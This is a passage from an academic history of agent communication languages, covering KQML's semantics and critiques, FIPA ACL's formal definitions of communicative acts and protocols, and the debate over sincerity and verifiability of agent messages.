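In *Communicative Actions for Artificial Agents* (1995), Cohen and Levesque objected that KQML left the meaning of its messages undefined. The working group had partly conceded this. The 1993 draft defines the performatives in English, which Finin and colleagues called "often ambiguous and sometimes self-contradictory", and refers readers to a separate paper for a formal framework. Two of the draft's examples contradict their captions. In one, an agent answers a question with a *reply*, but the caption labels it a *tell*. In the other, a series of answers ends with *eos*, for "end of stream", but the caption gives the last message as *sorry*, the performative for an agent that cannot give any more answers. These are slips in a draft, but a programmer working from it would have had to guess which version was right. Smith and Cohen pointed out that designers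 could not be sure they interpreted a performative the same way, and had no guidance for adding new ones.

Cohen and Levesque also objected to the word "performative", which Austin used for utterances that perform the act they name, such as "I name this ship". Sending *achieve* does not by itself achieve anything. Labrou and colleagues reported the objection but kept the word "for historical reasons".

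A more serious complaint was that KQML had no commissives, such as promises. Cohen and Levesque argued that the long list contained only two kinds of act, requests and assertions, with many kinds of content. *Ask-one* and *recommend-one*, for example, both request information. Suppose the retailer's agent sends an *achieve* to have order 417 shipped on Friday. The warehouse's agent can refuse with *sorry*, or report with *tell* once the order has left, but it has no standard way to say "I will". It could *tell* the retailer's agent that the order will ship on Friday, but this only reports a belief and creates no obligation. KQML's nearest equivalent to a promise was the *:force* parameter. A sender that set it to "permanent" guaranteed that it would never take back what the message meant. The parameter was meant to save other agents from rechecking conclusions they had drawn from the message,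 and it did not commit any agent to act.

### Labrou and Finin's semantics

Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin had published a first attempt at a formal semantics in 1994, and they developed it further after the critique. They gave each performative preconditions for the sender A and the receiver B, postconditions for both, and a completion condition, which describes the situation once the exchange has served its purpose. Labrou and Finin define *tell*, with content X, as follows:

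| Condition | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition for A | BEL(A, X) ∧ KNOW(A, WANT(B, KNOW(B, S))) | A believes X, and knows that B wants to know S |
| Precondition for B | INT(B, KNOW(B, S)) | B intends to know S |
| Postcondition for A | KNOW(A, KNOW(B, BEL(A, X))) | A knows that B knows that A believes X |
| Postcondition for B | KNOW(B, BEL(A, X)) | B knows that A believes X |
| Completion | KNOW(B, BEL(A, X)) | The same |

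Here S is either "B believes X" or "B does not believe X", so B is roughly trying to settle whether to believe X. The postconditions hold unless B answers with *sorry* or *error*. As with Cohen and Perrault's INFORM, a successful *tell* does not make B believe X. A can know that the message worked without a receipt, because KQML assumes the network delivers every message.

The first line of the table requires A to believe whatever it tells B, whereas the 1993 draft left honesty to each system. It also rules out *tell* for unsolicited information, because A must know that B wants to hear about X. The warehouse's agent could not use *tell* to warn a retailer about a fire unless the retailer had asked or subscribed. Labrou and Finin suggested a second performative, *proactive-tell*, which requires only that A believe X.

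These definitions address part of the critique, because two programmers can now see exactly where they disagree about *tell*. But Labrou and Finin did not define belief, knowledge, desire or intention, so the programmers still have to decide what counts as a belief in a program that only stores a table of dates. The retailer's agent also cannot check what the warehouse's agent believes, a difficulty that Singh later raised against all semantics of this kind. The new definitions alone did not supply the missing promises either.

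### What programmers did with KQML

One of the earliest tests was the Palo Alto Collaborative Testbed (PACT), in which four engineering teams at different sites designed a robotic arm together. Each team had its own software for one aspect of the arm, such as the control program or the sensors, and an agent that translated for that software. The agents used a KQML-like language with KIF as the content language. Finin and colleagues report that PACT relied heavily on *subscribe*. For example, one agent subscribed to the type of motor that moved the arm, so it could work out the consequences if another team changed the motor.

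PACT showed that the approach could connect existing programs that had not been designed to work together. However, the developers had first met to agree on what information the programs needed to exchange and in what form, and they wrote down much of the ontology only later. So PACT did not test whether agents could interpret each other's messages when their programmers had never spoken, which was the harder problem that a shared language was supposed to solve.

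Research groups developed their own dialects of KQML, and agents from different projects generally could not communicate with each other. Many agents also sent nearly every message as a variant of *tell*. For example, a programmer can replace an *achieve* with a *tell* whose content says that the sender wants an order shipped, and this works if the receiver is written to act on such content. But the receiver then has to read the content to find out whether the message is a request or a statement, which the performative was supposed to make unnecessary. A facilitator that does not understand the content cannot distinguish requests from statements.

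Many researchers blamed the lack of a formal semantics for KQML agents' failure to work together. Labrou and Finin disagreed, although they had written such a semantics themselves. They considered semantics the least important concern for anyone building an agent system, partly because formal definitions are hard to turn into programs. The logics of belief and intention behind them often have no efficient implementation, and some cannot be computed. If an agent has no representation of beliefs, its programmer will go by an intuitive idea of what *tell* means.

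Labrou and Finin also thought that most breakdowns happened before the meaning of a message became an issue. An agent has to find other agents, parse their messages, and know where to send its replies. KQML identified agents by names such as "warehouse", which gave no network address, and there was no public service where a new agent could register. Every project therefore wrote its own software for these jobs. Labrou and Finin observed that using KQML had in practice come to mean parsing messages and queueing them for delivery, and that small differences in how projects did this caused much of the failure to connect.

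This explains well why messages did not get through, but a common address book would not have helped two agents that interpreted *achieve* as different commitments. Builders could rank semantics last partly because the same people often wrote both ends of a conversation, or at least discussed them, as in PACT.

Labrou and Finin suggested specifying conversations, the sequences of messages that agents exchange in a task such as a query or an auction. In *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language* (1998), they defined the permitted sequences for KQML with a formal grammar, much as a grammar of English specifies which strings of words are sentences. A programmer can follow these rules without a theory of belief, and anyone who sees the messages can check whether the agents have followed them.

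## FIPA ACL: how the standard defined a message, 1996–2002

Nobody enforced a single version of KQML, and its dialects diverged. The other main agent language, FIPA ACL, came from an industrial standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), which had paying members, votes and numbered specifications. FIPA formally defined each message type in terms of beliefs and intentions, and required agents that used a type to follow its definition.

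### From a telecoms meeting to a standard

Leonardo Chiariglione, who worked at the Italian telecommunications laboratory CSELT, dated the idea of FIPA to December 1995 in *A guided tour to FIPA* (1997). He pointed to MPEG, the group behind the main digital video standards, as evidence that companies could agree on standards for a generic technology.

People from 26 companies and eight countries met at Imperial College London in April 1996 to discuss the plan. Chiariglione's *London meeting attendance list* has 34 names. Many worked for telephone companies (BT, France Télécom, NTT, Telia) or their suppliers (Alcatel, Nokia, Siemens), and others came from consumer electronics firms such as Sony and Philips, from IBM and from universities. Only one was based in the United States, and none had designed KQML. In a press release after the meeting, Chiariglione (1996) explained that "physical agents"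 were intelligent devices for the mass market. The word "physical" stayed in FIPA's name, although its ACL works equally well for ordinary software.

Representatives of five companies signed the founding papers in Geneva that September. In October, FIPA chose four target applications: personal assistants, travel booking, audio-visual entertainment, and the management of telephone networks. It then invited proposals for the technology these would need and received 17 by January 1997. France Télécom's submission included a language called Arcol. Rival submissions included the *Multi-Agent Interaction Language*, in which agents negotiated through fixed patterns such as the contract net.

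FIPA approved its first specification, FIPA 97, in Munich in October 1997 (Chiariglione, 1997). One of its seven parts defined the ACL. FIPA later split this part into separate documents on message structure, communicative acts and interaction protocols. On 3 December 2002, it promoted the documents on message structure and communicative acts to full standards, a status that normally required successful implementations and field trials.

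### Arcol and its logic

FIPA took the core of its ACL from Arcol. *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, by Sadek, Bretier and Panaget, describes Arcol as the communication language of Artimis, a program that could talk with callers by telephone. A laboratory version answered questions about a directory of France Télécom's voice services. Artimis used an inference engine to determine what to say, based on a logic from David Sadek's 1991 thesis. The logic resembles Cohen and Levesque's theory of intention, with an added operator for uncertainty. Artimis modelled both callers and other programs as agents with beliefs and intentions, so Sadek and colleagues could offer the same language for communicating with either.

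Arcol's formal definitions, small number of basic acts and working software made it attractive to a standards body. Sadek and colleagues also presented it as a cure for KQML's faults. They repeated Cohen and Levesque's complaint that KQML had no promises or agreements, and added some of their own. With KQML's *delete-all*, for example, a sender tells the receiver that it wants every sentence matching a pattern removed. If the pattern matches everything, a receiver that stores its reasoning rules alongside its facts should delete the rules too. It is also unclear whether an agent that removes a sentence should then believe the opposite or have no view.

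Arcol needs fewer acts than KQML because it expresses more in the content of a message. KQML has one performative, *tell*, for reporting what is in the sender's knowledge base and another, *insert*, for adding something to the receiver's. In Arcol, the sender does both by informing the receiver, either that the sender believes p or that the sender intends the receiver to believe p. This works only if the content language can express beliefs and intentions. Sadek and colleagues therefore wanted the same language for message content and for the definitions of the acts, and FIPA used its Semantic Language (SL) for both.

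Artimis's engine reasoned directly with the beliefs and intentions mentioned in the definitions. FIPA did not require this of other agents. A goal could exist only implicitly, in the "programming assumptions of a simple Java or database agent". A program that looks up delivery dates in a table could therefore use the language too, as long as someone could say what counted as its beliefs.

### A request to deliver a box

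The *Communicative Act Library Specification*, by FIPA (2002), defines 22 acts and gives examples of each. In the example for *agree*, one agent asks another to deliver a box. An earlier version, by FIPA (2000), identifies the two as a scheduler in a workshop and a robot. With these names filled in and the parameters slightly rearranged, the scheduler sends:

```
(request
   :sender       (agent-identifier :name scheduler)
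   :receiver     (set (agent-identifier :name robot))
   :reply-with   order567
   :protocol     fipa-request
   :language     fipa-sl
   :content      "((action (agent-identifier :name robot)
                     (deliver box017 (loc 12 19))))")
```

The robot agrees, but gives the job a low priority:

```
(agree
   :sender       (agent-identifier :name robot)
   :receiver     (set (agent-identifier :name scheduler))
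   :in-reply-to  order567
   :protocol     fipa-request
   :language     fipa-sl
   :content      "((action (agent-identifier :name robot)
                     (deliver box017 (loc 12 19)))
                   (priority order567 low))")
```

The messages look much like KQML. Each part has its own job:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| *request*, *agree* | Names the communicative act |
| :sender | Identifies the agent that performs the act |
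| :receiver | Lists the intended recipients; it holds a set, so one message can go to several agents |
| :content | Gives the action and who is to perform it; in *agree*, also a condition |
| :language | Names the content language, so the receiver knows how to parse the content |
| :ontology | Names the vocabulary that defines terms such as *deliver* and *loc*; both messages leave it out |
| :protocol | Names the pattern of messages that the conversation follows |
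| :reply-with | Gives a label for the receiver to use in its reply |
| :in-reply-to | Repeats that label, so the sender can match the reply to its request |

FIPA made only the performative compulsory, although it expected most messages to have a sender, a receiver and content too. Without an ontology, the scheduler and the robot need some other way to agree on what the content means. For example, the messages don't show whether 12 and 19 are coordinates or an aisle and a shelf. In another of FIPA's examples, about selling plums, the message names a *fruit-market* ontology.

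In FIPA ACL, an agent that agrees to a request states the condition under which it will act. In the standard's example, an agent agrees to deliver a box and gives "low priority" as the condition. This is an odd condition, since the requesting agent can't tell from it when the box will arrive. FIPA also suggested a more useful arrangement, in which a contractor agrees to act once the manager has sent it a further message, so that it waits until the manager is ready.

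### Operators for states of mind

FIPA's definitions use four operators for what goes on in an agent:

| Formula | In words |
|---|---|
| B_i p | Agent i believes p |
| U_i p | Agent i is uncertain about p but thinks p more likely than not |
| C_i p | Agent i wants p to be true now |
| I_i p | Agent i intends to bring p about |

An agent cannot both believe p and be uncertain about it. If agent i thinks p is unlikely, it has the uncertainty attitude toward ¬p, written U_i ¬p. If it thinks the chances are even, it has neither attitude. An intention is a persistent goal that makes the agent act, and it is built on choice as in Cohen and Levesque's theory.

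The formulas use two abbreviations. Bif_i p means that i believes either p or its negation. Uif_i p means that i is uncertain about p but considers either p or its negation more likely.

FIPA defined each act by its feasibility preconditions (FP), which must hold before an agent performs the act, and its rational effect (RE), the result an agent aims to achieve by performing it. Some preconditions concern whether the sender can perform the act sincerely. Others concern whether the act is relevant in the circumstances, and FIPA related these to Grice's maxims of quantity and relation.

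### Deriving *inform*

Suppose the warehouse's agent, i, wants the retailer's agent, j, to believe φ, that order 417 ships on Friday. Sadek and colleagues arrived at the definition of *inform* in three steps:

1. An agent cannot sincerely inform another of something it does not believe, so the first precondition is B_i φ.
2. Informing somebody of what they already believe is pointless. The first version of *inform* therefore added ¬B_i B_j φ, which means that the sender does not think the receiver already believes φ.
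3. Sadek and colleagues also wanted separate acts for confirming something the receiver suspects and for correcting a mistake. Under the first version, a sender that thought the receiver was unsure could have used either *inform* or *confirm*. They therefore extended the second precondition to exclude every case in which the sender thinks the receiver already leans one way or has made up its mind.

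FIPA adopted the resulting definitions:

| Act | Feasibility preconditions | Rational effect |
|---|---|---|
| *inform*(j, φ) | B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ) | B_j φ |
| *confirm*(j, φ) | B_i φ ∧ B_i U_j φ | B_j φ |
| *disconfirm*(j, φ) | B_i ¬φ ∧ B_i(U_j φ ∨ B_j φ) | B_j ¬φ |

The right act for the warehouse's agent now depends on what it thinks the retailer's agent believes:

| The warehouse's agent thinks that the retailer's agent… | Act |
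|---|---|
| (it has no idea) | *inform* that the order ships on Friday |
| thinks Friday likely but is not sure | *confirm* that it ships on Friday |
| thinks Friday unlikely, or believes it is wrong | *disconfirm* that it does not ship on Friday |
| already believes that it ships on Friday | None |

No two of these acts are available for the same purpose, because *inform* requires the sender not to attribute any view to the receiver, while the other two require it to attribute particular views. Sadek and colleagues concluded that an agent would always have "at most one" suitable act, but it may have none. Suppose the warehouse's agent knows that the retailer's agent has made up its mind about Friday, but not which way. A person in this position would simply say "it ships on Friday", but the warehouse's agent cannot use *inform*, because it believes Bif_j φ, and cannot use *confirm* or *disconfirm*,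 because it doesn't know whether the retailer's agent is right.

FIPA pointed out that the sender does not have to find out what the receiver believes before using *inform*. The precondition only rules out the act if the sender already has a belief about what the receiver believes. In the underlying theory, *inform* has infinitely many preconditions about nested beliefs, such as what the sender i believes that the receiver j believes that i believes. FIPA printed this full version too, but offered the shorter formula for practical use.

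### Deriving *request*

The preconditions of *request* depend partly on the action requested. In the act library, *request*(j, a) has this definition:

FP: FP(a)[i\j] ∧ B_i Agent(j, a) ∧ ¬B_i I_j Done(a)

RE: Done(a)

The first part contains the preconditions of action *a* that concern the sender's own state of mind. Delivering a box has none, so this part requires nothing of the scheduler. The second part requires the scheduler to believe that the robot is the one who would perform the action. The third requires that the scheduler not believe the robot already intends to deliver the box, which corresponds to Searle's rule against pointless requests. The rational effect is that the robot has delivered the box.

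An annex to the same document gives the last precondition as B_i ¬PG_j Done(a), where PG stands for a persistent goal. The scheduler must therefore believe that the robot has no such goal. If it knows nothing about the robot's plans, it may send the request under the main definition but not under the annex. FIPA called the annex normative, meaning that agents had to follow it, but added that readers could treat it as informative because it contained nothing new. As a result, careful programmers could follow different rules for requests, one of the language's most basic acts.

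The first part of the formula matters more when an agent requests a message instead of a delivery. A yes/no question, *query-if*, is a request that the receiver perform *inform-if*, which means informing the sender either that φ is true or that it is false. One precondition of *inform-if* is that the informer doesn't think the other agent already has a view. In a question, that other agent is the one asking. FIPA's definition of *query-if* therefore requires that the asker has no view of its own:

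¬Bif_i φ ∧ ¬Uif_i φ ∧ ¬B_i I_j Done(⟨j, *inform-if*(i, φ)⟩)

A teacher who knows the answer could not use *query-if* to test a pupil. A retailer's agent that thinks Friday is likely and only wants to make sure could not use it either, and should instead request that the receiver confirm or disconfirm the date.

### Eighteen more acts from the first four

FIPA treated *inform*, *request*, *confirm* and *disconfirm* as primitive and built the other 18 acts from them. Some examples show how:

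| Act | Built from |
|---|---|
| *agree* | Inform the receiver that the sender intends to perform an action |
| *accept-proposal* | Inform the receiver that the sender intends the receiver to perform an action |
| *propose* | Inform the receiver that the sender will intend to act if the receiver intends it to |
| *cancel* | Disconfirm that the sender still intends the receiver to act |
| *refuse* | Disconfirm that the action is feasible, then inform the receiver of the reason |
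| *subscribe* | Ask the receiver to report a value, and to report it again whenever it changes |

*Inform-if* is what FIPA called a macro act, which agents can plan and request but cannot send. An agent asked to perform *inform-if* sends an ordinary *inform*, because it must choose one of the two answers.

FIPA added *agree*, one of the messages missing from KQML. *Agree* inherits its preconditions from *inform*, so the robot must believe that it intends to deliver the box. FIPA's logic assumes that agents are never wrong about their own states of mind, so believing that it intends to deliver the box amounts to intending it. Searle's sincerity condition for promises therefore follows from the one for assertions. His essential condition, that the speaker takes on an obligation, does not follow, because in the formula a robot that agrees only reports an intention.

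FIPA's English descriptions sometimes require more than the formulas. An agent sends *request-when* to ask another to act once something becomes true. Under the English description, the receiver should either refuse or commit to acting, but in the formula the sender only informs the receiver of what it intends.

The definition of *refuse* has a similar problem. By FIPA's definition, an agent that refuses believes that the action is not feasible for it. This fits an account with insufficient funds, which is FIPA's example, or an agent that lacks permission. It fits less well when a warehouse could ship on Friday but its owner would rather serve another customer. The warehouse's agent would have to stretch "feasible" to cover the owner's preferences or find another way to say no.

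*Cancel* is also weaker than it sounds, because the sender only tells the receiver that it no longer intends the receiver to act. If the robot is already on its way, the scheduler should therefore send a separate request to stop. FIPA nevertheless recommended *cancel* for ending subscriptions, but admitted in a footnote that the formula might not capture that use.

### From goals to messages and back

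FIPA's definitions describe single acts, and five further properties connect them to what agents plan and what they conclude. In the table, ⇒ means "implies":

| | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I_i p ⇒ I_i Done(a₁ \| … \| aₙ) | An agent that intends p also intends that somebody perform one of the acts it knows of whose RE is p, unless it has a reason against them |
| 2 | I_i Done(a) ⇒ B_i Feasible(a) ∨ I_i B_i Feasible(a) | An agent that intends an act believes that the act is feasible or tries to make it so |
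| 3 | I_i Done(a) ⇒ I_i RE(a) | An agent that intends an act also intends its RE |
| 4 | B_i(Done(a) ∧ Agent(j, a) ⇒ I_j RE(a)) | An agent that observes another's act believes that the other intends its RE |
| 5 | B_i(Done(a) ⇒ FP(a)) | An agent that observes an act believes that its lasting FPs hold |

The first two properties can generate a plan, much as Cohen and Perrault's operators do. Suppose a customer has asked the retailer's agent whether order 417 ships on Friday, and the agent does not know.

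1. The agent wants the customer to know the answer. *Inform-if* has this as its rational effect, so by property 1 the agent intends to perform it.
2. *Inform-if* requires the agent to know the answer itself. By property 2, it now intends to find out.
3. An *inform-if* from the warehouse's agent would have that effect, and the retailer's agent believes that the warehouse's agent knows the date. By property 1 again, it intends the warehouse's agent to perform the act.
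4. A *request* has the requested action as its rational effect. The retailer's agent has no view about Friday, so the preconditions of *query-if* hold, and it sends the question.

Properties 4 and 5 cover what the receiver can conclude about the sender. When the warehouse's agent receives the question, it can conclude that the retailer's agent intends to get an answer (property 4) and does not already know the answer (property 5). If the warehouse's agent replies with *inform*, the retailer's agent can likewise conclude that the warehouse's agent wants it to believe the order ships on Friday and believes this itself. FIPA also gave a stricter version of property 4, in which the sender intends the receiver to recognise its intention, as in Grice's account of meaning.

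Property 5 is only as reliable as the sender, and FIPA placed insincere agents outside the scope of the specification. Even if the warehouse's agent is sincere, it may be mistaken, so the retailer's agent cannot conclude that the order ships on Friday. FIPA left the receiver to decide whether to believe the message, based on its trust in the sender's "sincerity and reliability".

A message's rational effect is not guaranteed. FIPA illustrated this with Harry, who is planning a barbecue and asks Sally whether it is raining. Harry can assume that Sally understands what he wants to know, but not that she will tell him, because she is independent and may be busy. Sadek's earlier work had called the rational effect the "perlocutionary effect", which was Austin's term.

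An agent that follows the definitions may therefore ignore every question it receives. Arcol included a remedy that Sadek and colleagues called the Minimal Cooperativeness Protocol. An agent that recognises another agent's intention should adopt it, unless it has some objection. Sally would then tell Harry about the rain. The agent might also pass a request to somebody better able to help.

Two optional protocols let an agent give a more informative answer when a search finds nothing. In one example, a traveller's assistant asks a hotel's agent for a double room with a bath and satellite television for less than 300 francs. If the hotel's agent replies only that it has no such room, the assistant may need up to nine more questions to try showers, ordinary television and so on. Under the Corrective-Answers Protocol, the hotel's agent replies that it has no double rooms under 300 francs, and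 none with both a bath and satellite television. The assistant can then work out the remaining answers without asking. Under the Suggestive-Answers Protocol, the hotel's agent also offers the closest alternatives, two double rooms at 450 francs.

FIPA's 2002 act library includes none of these protocols. They require agents to reason about each other's wishes, which Artimis could do but many simpler programs could not.

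### Interaction protocols for simple programs

FIPA's interaction protocols make replies predictable without requiring agents to be helpful. Each protocol lists the messages an agent may send at each point in a conversation. In FIPA's *fipa-request*, which the scheduler and the robot use, the agent that receives a request either refuses or agrees. If it agrees, it later sends either *failure* or an *inform* that reports success and gives any result. The scheduler can therefore expect another message from the robot about box017.

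FIPA also adapted Reid Smith's Contract Net and added explicit messages for turning down a bid. FIPA's own examples about plums fit its steps:

1. A buyer sends a call for proposals (*cfp*) to several sellers. It wants 50 boxes of plums at a price below 10.
2. Each seller replies with *propose* or *refuse* before a deadline. One proposes to sell the plums for $5.
3. The buyer sends *accept-proposal* to the seller it has chosen and *reject-proposal* to the others, for example because their price is too high.
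4. The chosen seller does the work and reports with *inform*, or sends *failure* if something went wrong.

Under the formal definitions, the seller proposes by stating that it will intend to sell the plums if the buyer intends it to. The buyer accepts by stating that it does intend the seller to sell them. Together, these statements imply that the seller intends to sell the plums.

A seller's program doesn't have to perform this deduction. Its programmer can write one rule that proposes a price when the buyer's limit is high enough, and another that ships the plums when *accept-proposal* arrives. JADE, a toolkit for building agents in Java, provides the buyer's side of the exchange ready-made as *ContractNetInitiator*, so the programmer only fills in what the agent should do with each kind of reply.

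FIPA described its protocols as plans worked out in advance. In principle, a reasoning agent could derive the same sequence of messages from the definitions and the five properties, while a simple program only has to follow it. Sadek and colleagues had seen fixed sequences as a limitation. They contrasted their own protocols with the Contract Net because they wanted agents to react to each message as it came, as people do. FIPA kept both Arcol's definitions and the fixed sequences, so agents like Artimis could in principle talk to programs with a few rules.

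The standard's definitions sometimes conflict with its protocols. Suppose the robot always obeys and believes that the scheduler expects it to. *Agree* has the preconditions of *inform*, so the robot should not use it to tell the scheduler something the scheduler already thinks is likely. Under the definitions, it should use *confirm* instead. But a robot programmed to follow the *fipa-request* protocol will still send *agree*, and the scheduler will understand it.

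### What an agent had to do to comply

FIPA required compliant agents to implement only one of the 22 acts, *not-understood*, which an agent uses to report that it could not understand a message and to give a reason, such as an ontology it does not recognise. The other acts were optional, but an agent that implemented one had to use it as FIPA defined it. For example, an agent could omit *agree*, but if it included the act, it could not use it merely to acknowledge receipt of a message.

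Like KQML's rule, this allowed two compliant agents to have almost no acts in common. But because they shared *not-understood*, an agent that received an unfamiliar message could report the problem instead of staying silent. FIPA also found this act the hardest to define. It conceded that the formula could not fully express what it means to fail to understand something, and that the agent receiving a *not-understood* message might not understand the reason given.

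FIPA also tried to control how new acts were added to the language. Under the experimental version of August 2001, anyone proposing one had to supply a description, a formal model in SL, examples and good documentation. FIPA (2001) also asked for evidence that the act met a fairly general need and that combining existing acts would be cumbersome. The 2002 standard dropped these criteria, but a new act still needed a name that did not clash with any in the library.

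FIPA acknowledged in the standard that it had not solved the problem of testing whether agents followed the definitions, and promised further work. An outside tester could check whether the robot answered a *request* with *agree* or *refuse*, as the protocol required. To check whether the robot's *agree* met the definition, the tester would have to establish what the robot intended, which the tester could not do from the messages alone.

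## The dispute over sincerity: private beliefs or public commitments, 1993–2013

An agent's beliefs and intentions are hard to test. This matters little when one company writes all the agents, but when they have different owners, a sender may have good reasons to lie. Researchers disagreed about whether a standard for such agents could rest on private beliefs. Defenders of mentalist semantics continued to define a message's meaning in terms of beliefs and intentions, while critics proposed commitment semantics, which defines it by the public obligations the message creates.

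### What FIPA assumed about honesty

FIPA called an agent "sincere" if it believes what it sends in an *inform*. The message then "entitles" the receiver to believe that the sender believes the content, but not to believe the content itself.

FIPA mentioned insincere agents in a footnote to *confirm* and *disconfirm*. It conceded that "arguably there are situations where an agent might not want to be sincere", gave the protection of confidential information as an example, and placed these cases outside the scope of the specification. FIPA also described the sender of *inform* as sincere, but without a footnote. Confidential information is an odd example, because under the standard an agent could already keep a secret honestly by sending *refuse* in reply to a yes/no question. Negotiation is a harder case, since an agent may gain by making the other side believe something false.

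FIPA's English entitles a receiver to believe that the sender is sincere, which leaves the receiver free not to. In its formulas the receiver believes this automatically, so they cannot represent a receiver that suspects a lie. They also make the sender's belief in what it says a precondition of *inform*, so on a strict reading a warehouse's agent that knowingly gives a false date has not performed the act. This makes insincerity more like one of Austin's misfires than an abuse, in which the act is still performed.

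### Why a self-interested agent lies

Suppose the warehouse would ship an order for any price above $80, and the retailer would pay up to $100. Their agents have agreed to state their limits and split the difference. If both are honest, the price is $90. If the warehouse's agent claims that it cannot go below $90, the price rises to $95. The retailer's agent can likewise claim that it cannot pay more than $85. If both lie, their stated limits no longer overlap and the deal fails, although any price between $80 and $100 would have suited both.

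In *Rules of Encounter* (1994), Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin studied negotiations in which agents can gain by lying. In some of their examples, agents exchange delivery jobs to save travel, and an agent can sometimes get a better deal by hiding a job or inventing one. They looked for negotiation rules under which agents gain nothing by lying, rather than requiring agents to be honest.

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey had described one such rule that would suit the Contract Net. Every bidder submits a sealed price, the lowest bidder wins, and the buyer pays the winner the second-lowest price. If shipping costs the warehouse $80 and its cheapest rival bids $95, the warehouse receives $95 whether it bids $80 or $94. A bid above $95 would lose it a profitable job. A bid below $80 would change the result only if a rival had also bid below $80, and the warehouse would then win at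 a loss. The warehouse's agent therefore does best to bid its true cost. The rule gives it no reason to be honest about anything else, such as whether the lorry will leave on Friday.

In *Toward a Theory of Honesty and Trust Among Communicating Autonomous Agents* (1993), Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Edmund Durfee dropped the assumptions that messages are true and that receivers believe them. In their model, the sender estimates how each possible message would change the receiver's behaviour and sends the one with the best expected result for itself. The receiver can reason about the sender's motives in the same way. In some of their examples, sending a message is worthwhile even though the receiver may not believe it. In others, the risk of disbelief makes communication useless.

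In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a receiver can learn from cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that don't commit the sender to anything and don't themselves affect its payoff. The answer depends on how far apart the sender's and receiver's interests are.

An order will arrive some time in the next 100 hours, with every moment equally likely, and only the warehouse's agent knows when. The retailer's agent has to book staff to unload it and wants them there when it arrives. The warehouse's agent wants them booked for 10 hours later, to give its driver some slack. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the booked time and the time that side prefers.

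If the retailer's agent believed exact times, the warehouse's agent would add 10 hours to the true one. A retailer's agent that expected this would subtract 10, so the warehouse's agent would add 20, and so on. Exact reports are therefore useless, but vaguer ones can work:

1. The warehouse's agent reports only "early", for an arrival within 30 hours, or "late".
2. The retailer's agent books the middle of the range, which is hour 15 for "early" and hour 65 for "late".
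3. If the order will arrive at hour 30, the warehouse's agent would like a booking at hour 40. This is halfway between 15 and 65, so it does not mind which message it sends.
4. For any earlier arrival it prefers the booking at 15, and for any later arrival the booking at 65. It therefore has no reason to lie.

The retailer's typical error (root mean square) falls from 29 hours without a message to 18 hours with one. A scheme with three messages would work only if the two preferred times were less than about 8 hours apart. If they were 25 hours or more apart, the retailer's agent would learn nothing even from "early" and "late". Exact and honest reports, which FIPA took for granted, are in the sender's interest only if both sides want the same booking.

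### Singh's objection: nobody can check

Munindar Singh presented his objections at a FIPA meeting in April 1997 and published a longer version in 1998. He argued that when agents from different companies fail to work together, someone must be able to find out which one broke the standard.

Under FIPA's definitions, even access to an agent's program might not settle whether the agent believes what it says. A tester could look for the word "raining" in a data structure called *beliefs*, but most practical agents have no such structure. Two agents whose *beliefs* structures have the same contents may still behave differently because the rest of their code differs. Compliance would then depend on how the developer had documented the agent, and Singh pointed out that any developer could meet the standard by adding the comment "This program is correct".

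FIPA's definitions came from Artimis, a telephone information service, and such a service normally has no reason to deceive its callers. Singh concluded that the same language was unusable where agents could not be assumed sincere, as in electronic commerce and most negotiation. People handle such situations with conventions that do not depend on private intentions. At an auction, a successful bidder owes the price even if he never meant to pay. Singh's *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* gives a similar example from online shopping, where clicking "submit" authorises a charge whatever the customer believed at the time.

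FIPA's rules can also prevent honest agents from sending useful messages. For example, after a buyer and a seller finish haggling, the seller's agent might say, "Okay, so the price is $5". The buyer's agent already believes this, and the seller's agent knows that it does, so FIPA's definitions rule out *inform*, *confirm* and *disconfirm*. The repetition is still useful because it puts the agreed price on record and ends the negotiation. A defender of FIPA could reply that the seller's agent should instead accept the buyer's proposal to pay $5, which reports an intention and not a price. This would work here, but the developer has to find new content for a message meant only to repeat something.

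Singh's argument shows that a standard cannot use agents' beliefs to settle disputes between companies that keep their code private. Beliefs may still be relevant to communication, because an agent's designer may need them to decide what the agent should send.

### Wooldridge's verification problem

Michael Wooldridge restated the difficulty as a problem in computer science. Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, describes a system of agents by their programs, the states each program can be in, and two languages. The agents send messages in one language, and the other is a logic for describing the agents. The semantics assigns each message a formula in this logic, which must be true of the sender. For *inform*(φ), the formula might be "the sender believes φ". The verification problem is then:

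*Given a program and the semantics of the language it uses, decide whether the program satisfies the required formula whenever it sends a message.*

How hard this is depends on the logic and on how its formulas relate to the program:

| Logic used for the semantics | Link to the program | Can a computer decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | The content must follow from simple facts in the program's state | Yes, but the problem is co-NP-complete |
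| Propositional logic of knowledge | Knowledge is defined by the states that the program can tell apart | Yes, but the problem is co-NP-complete |
| FIPA's SL | No agreed way to derive beliefs and intentions from a program | Not in general |

For a co-NP-complete problem, a single counterexample quickly proves a violation, but every known method for proving compliance can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. With 30 independent yes/no facts, a simple checker may have to try about a billion combinations. FIPA's SL is harder to check because it contains first-order logic, and no algorithm can decide for every pair of first-order formulas whether one follows from the other. A tester also faces an earlier obstacle, because this reasoning can't start without a list of the agent's beliefs.

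Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, avoids that obstacle by defining knowledge in terms of a program's states. An agent program has variables with starting values, positions in the code, and actions that change variables or send messages. Each statement has the form

(ℓ; C ↪ α; ℓ′)

which means that at position ℓ, if condition C holds, the program performs action α and moves to position ℓ′. The agent's local state consists of its position and the values of its variables. Agent i knows φ, written K_i φ, if φ is true at every moment of the run when i is in the same local state as now. The rule for *inform* is

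do_i(inform_{i,j}(φ)) ⇒ K_i φ

so an agent may inform another only of what it knows in this sense.

Wooldridge illustrates the method with an eight-line program. It sets x to 5 and skips a line that would send the false message that x is not 5. It then commits to not reporting that x is greater than 6 until x equals 7, adds 1 to x until x reaches 7, and sends the report. The program complies because it never reaches the line with the false message, but a tester who only scanned the code for false statements would wrongly reject it. Wooldridge describes the full proof as straightforward but somewhat lengthy, even for a program this small.

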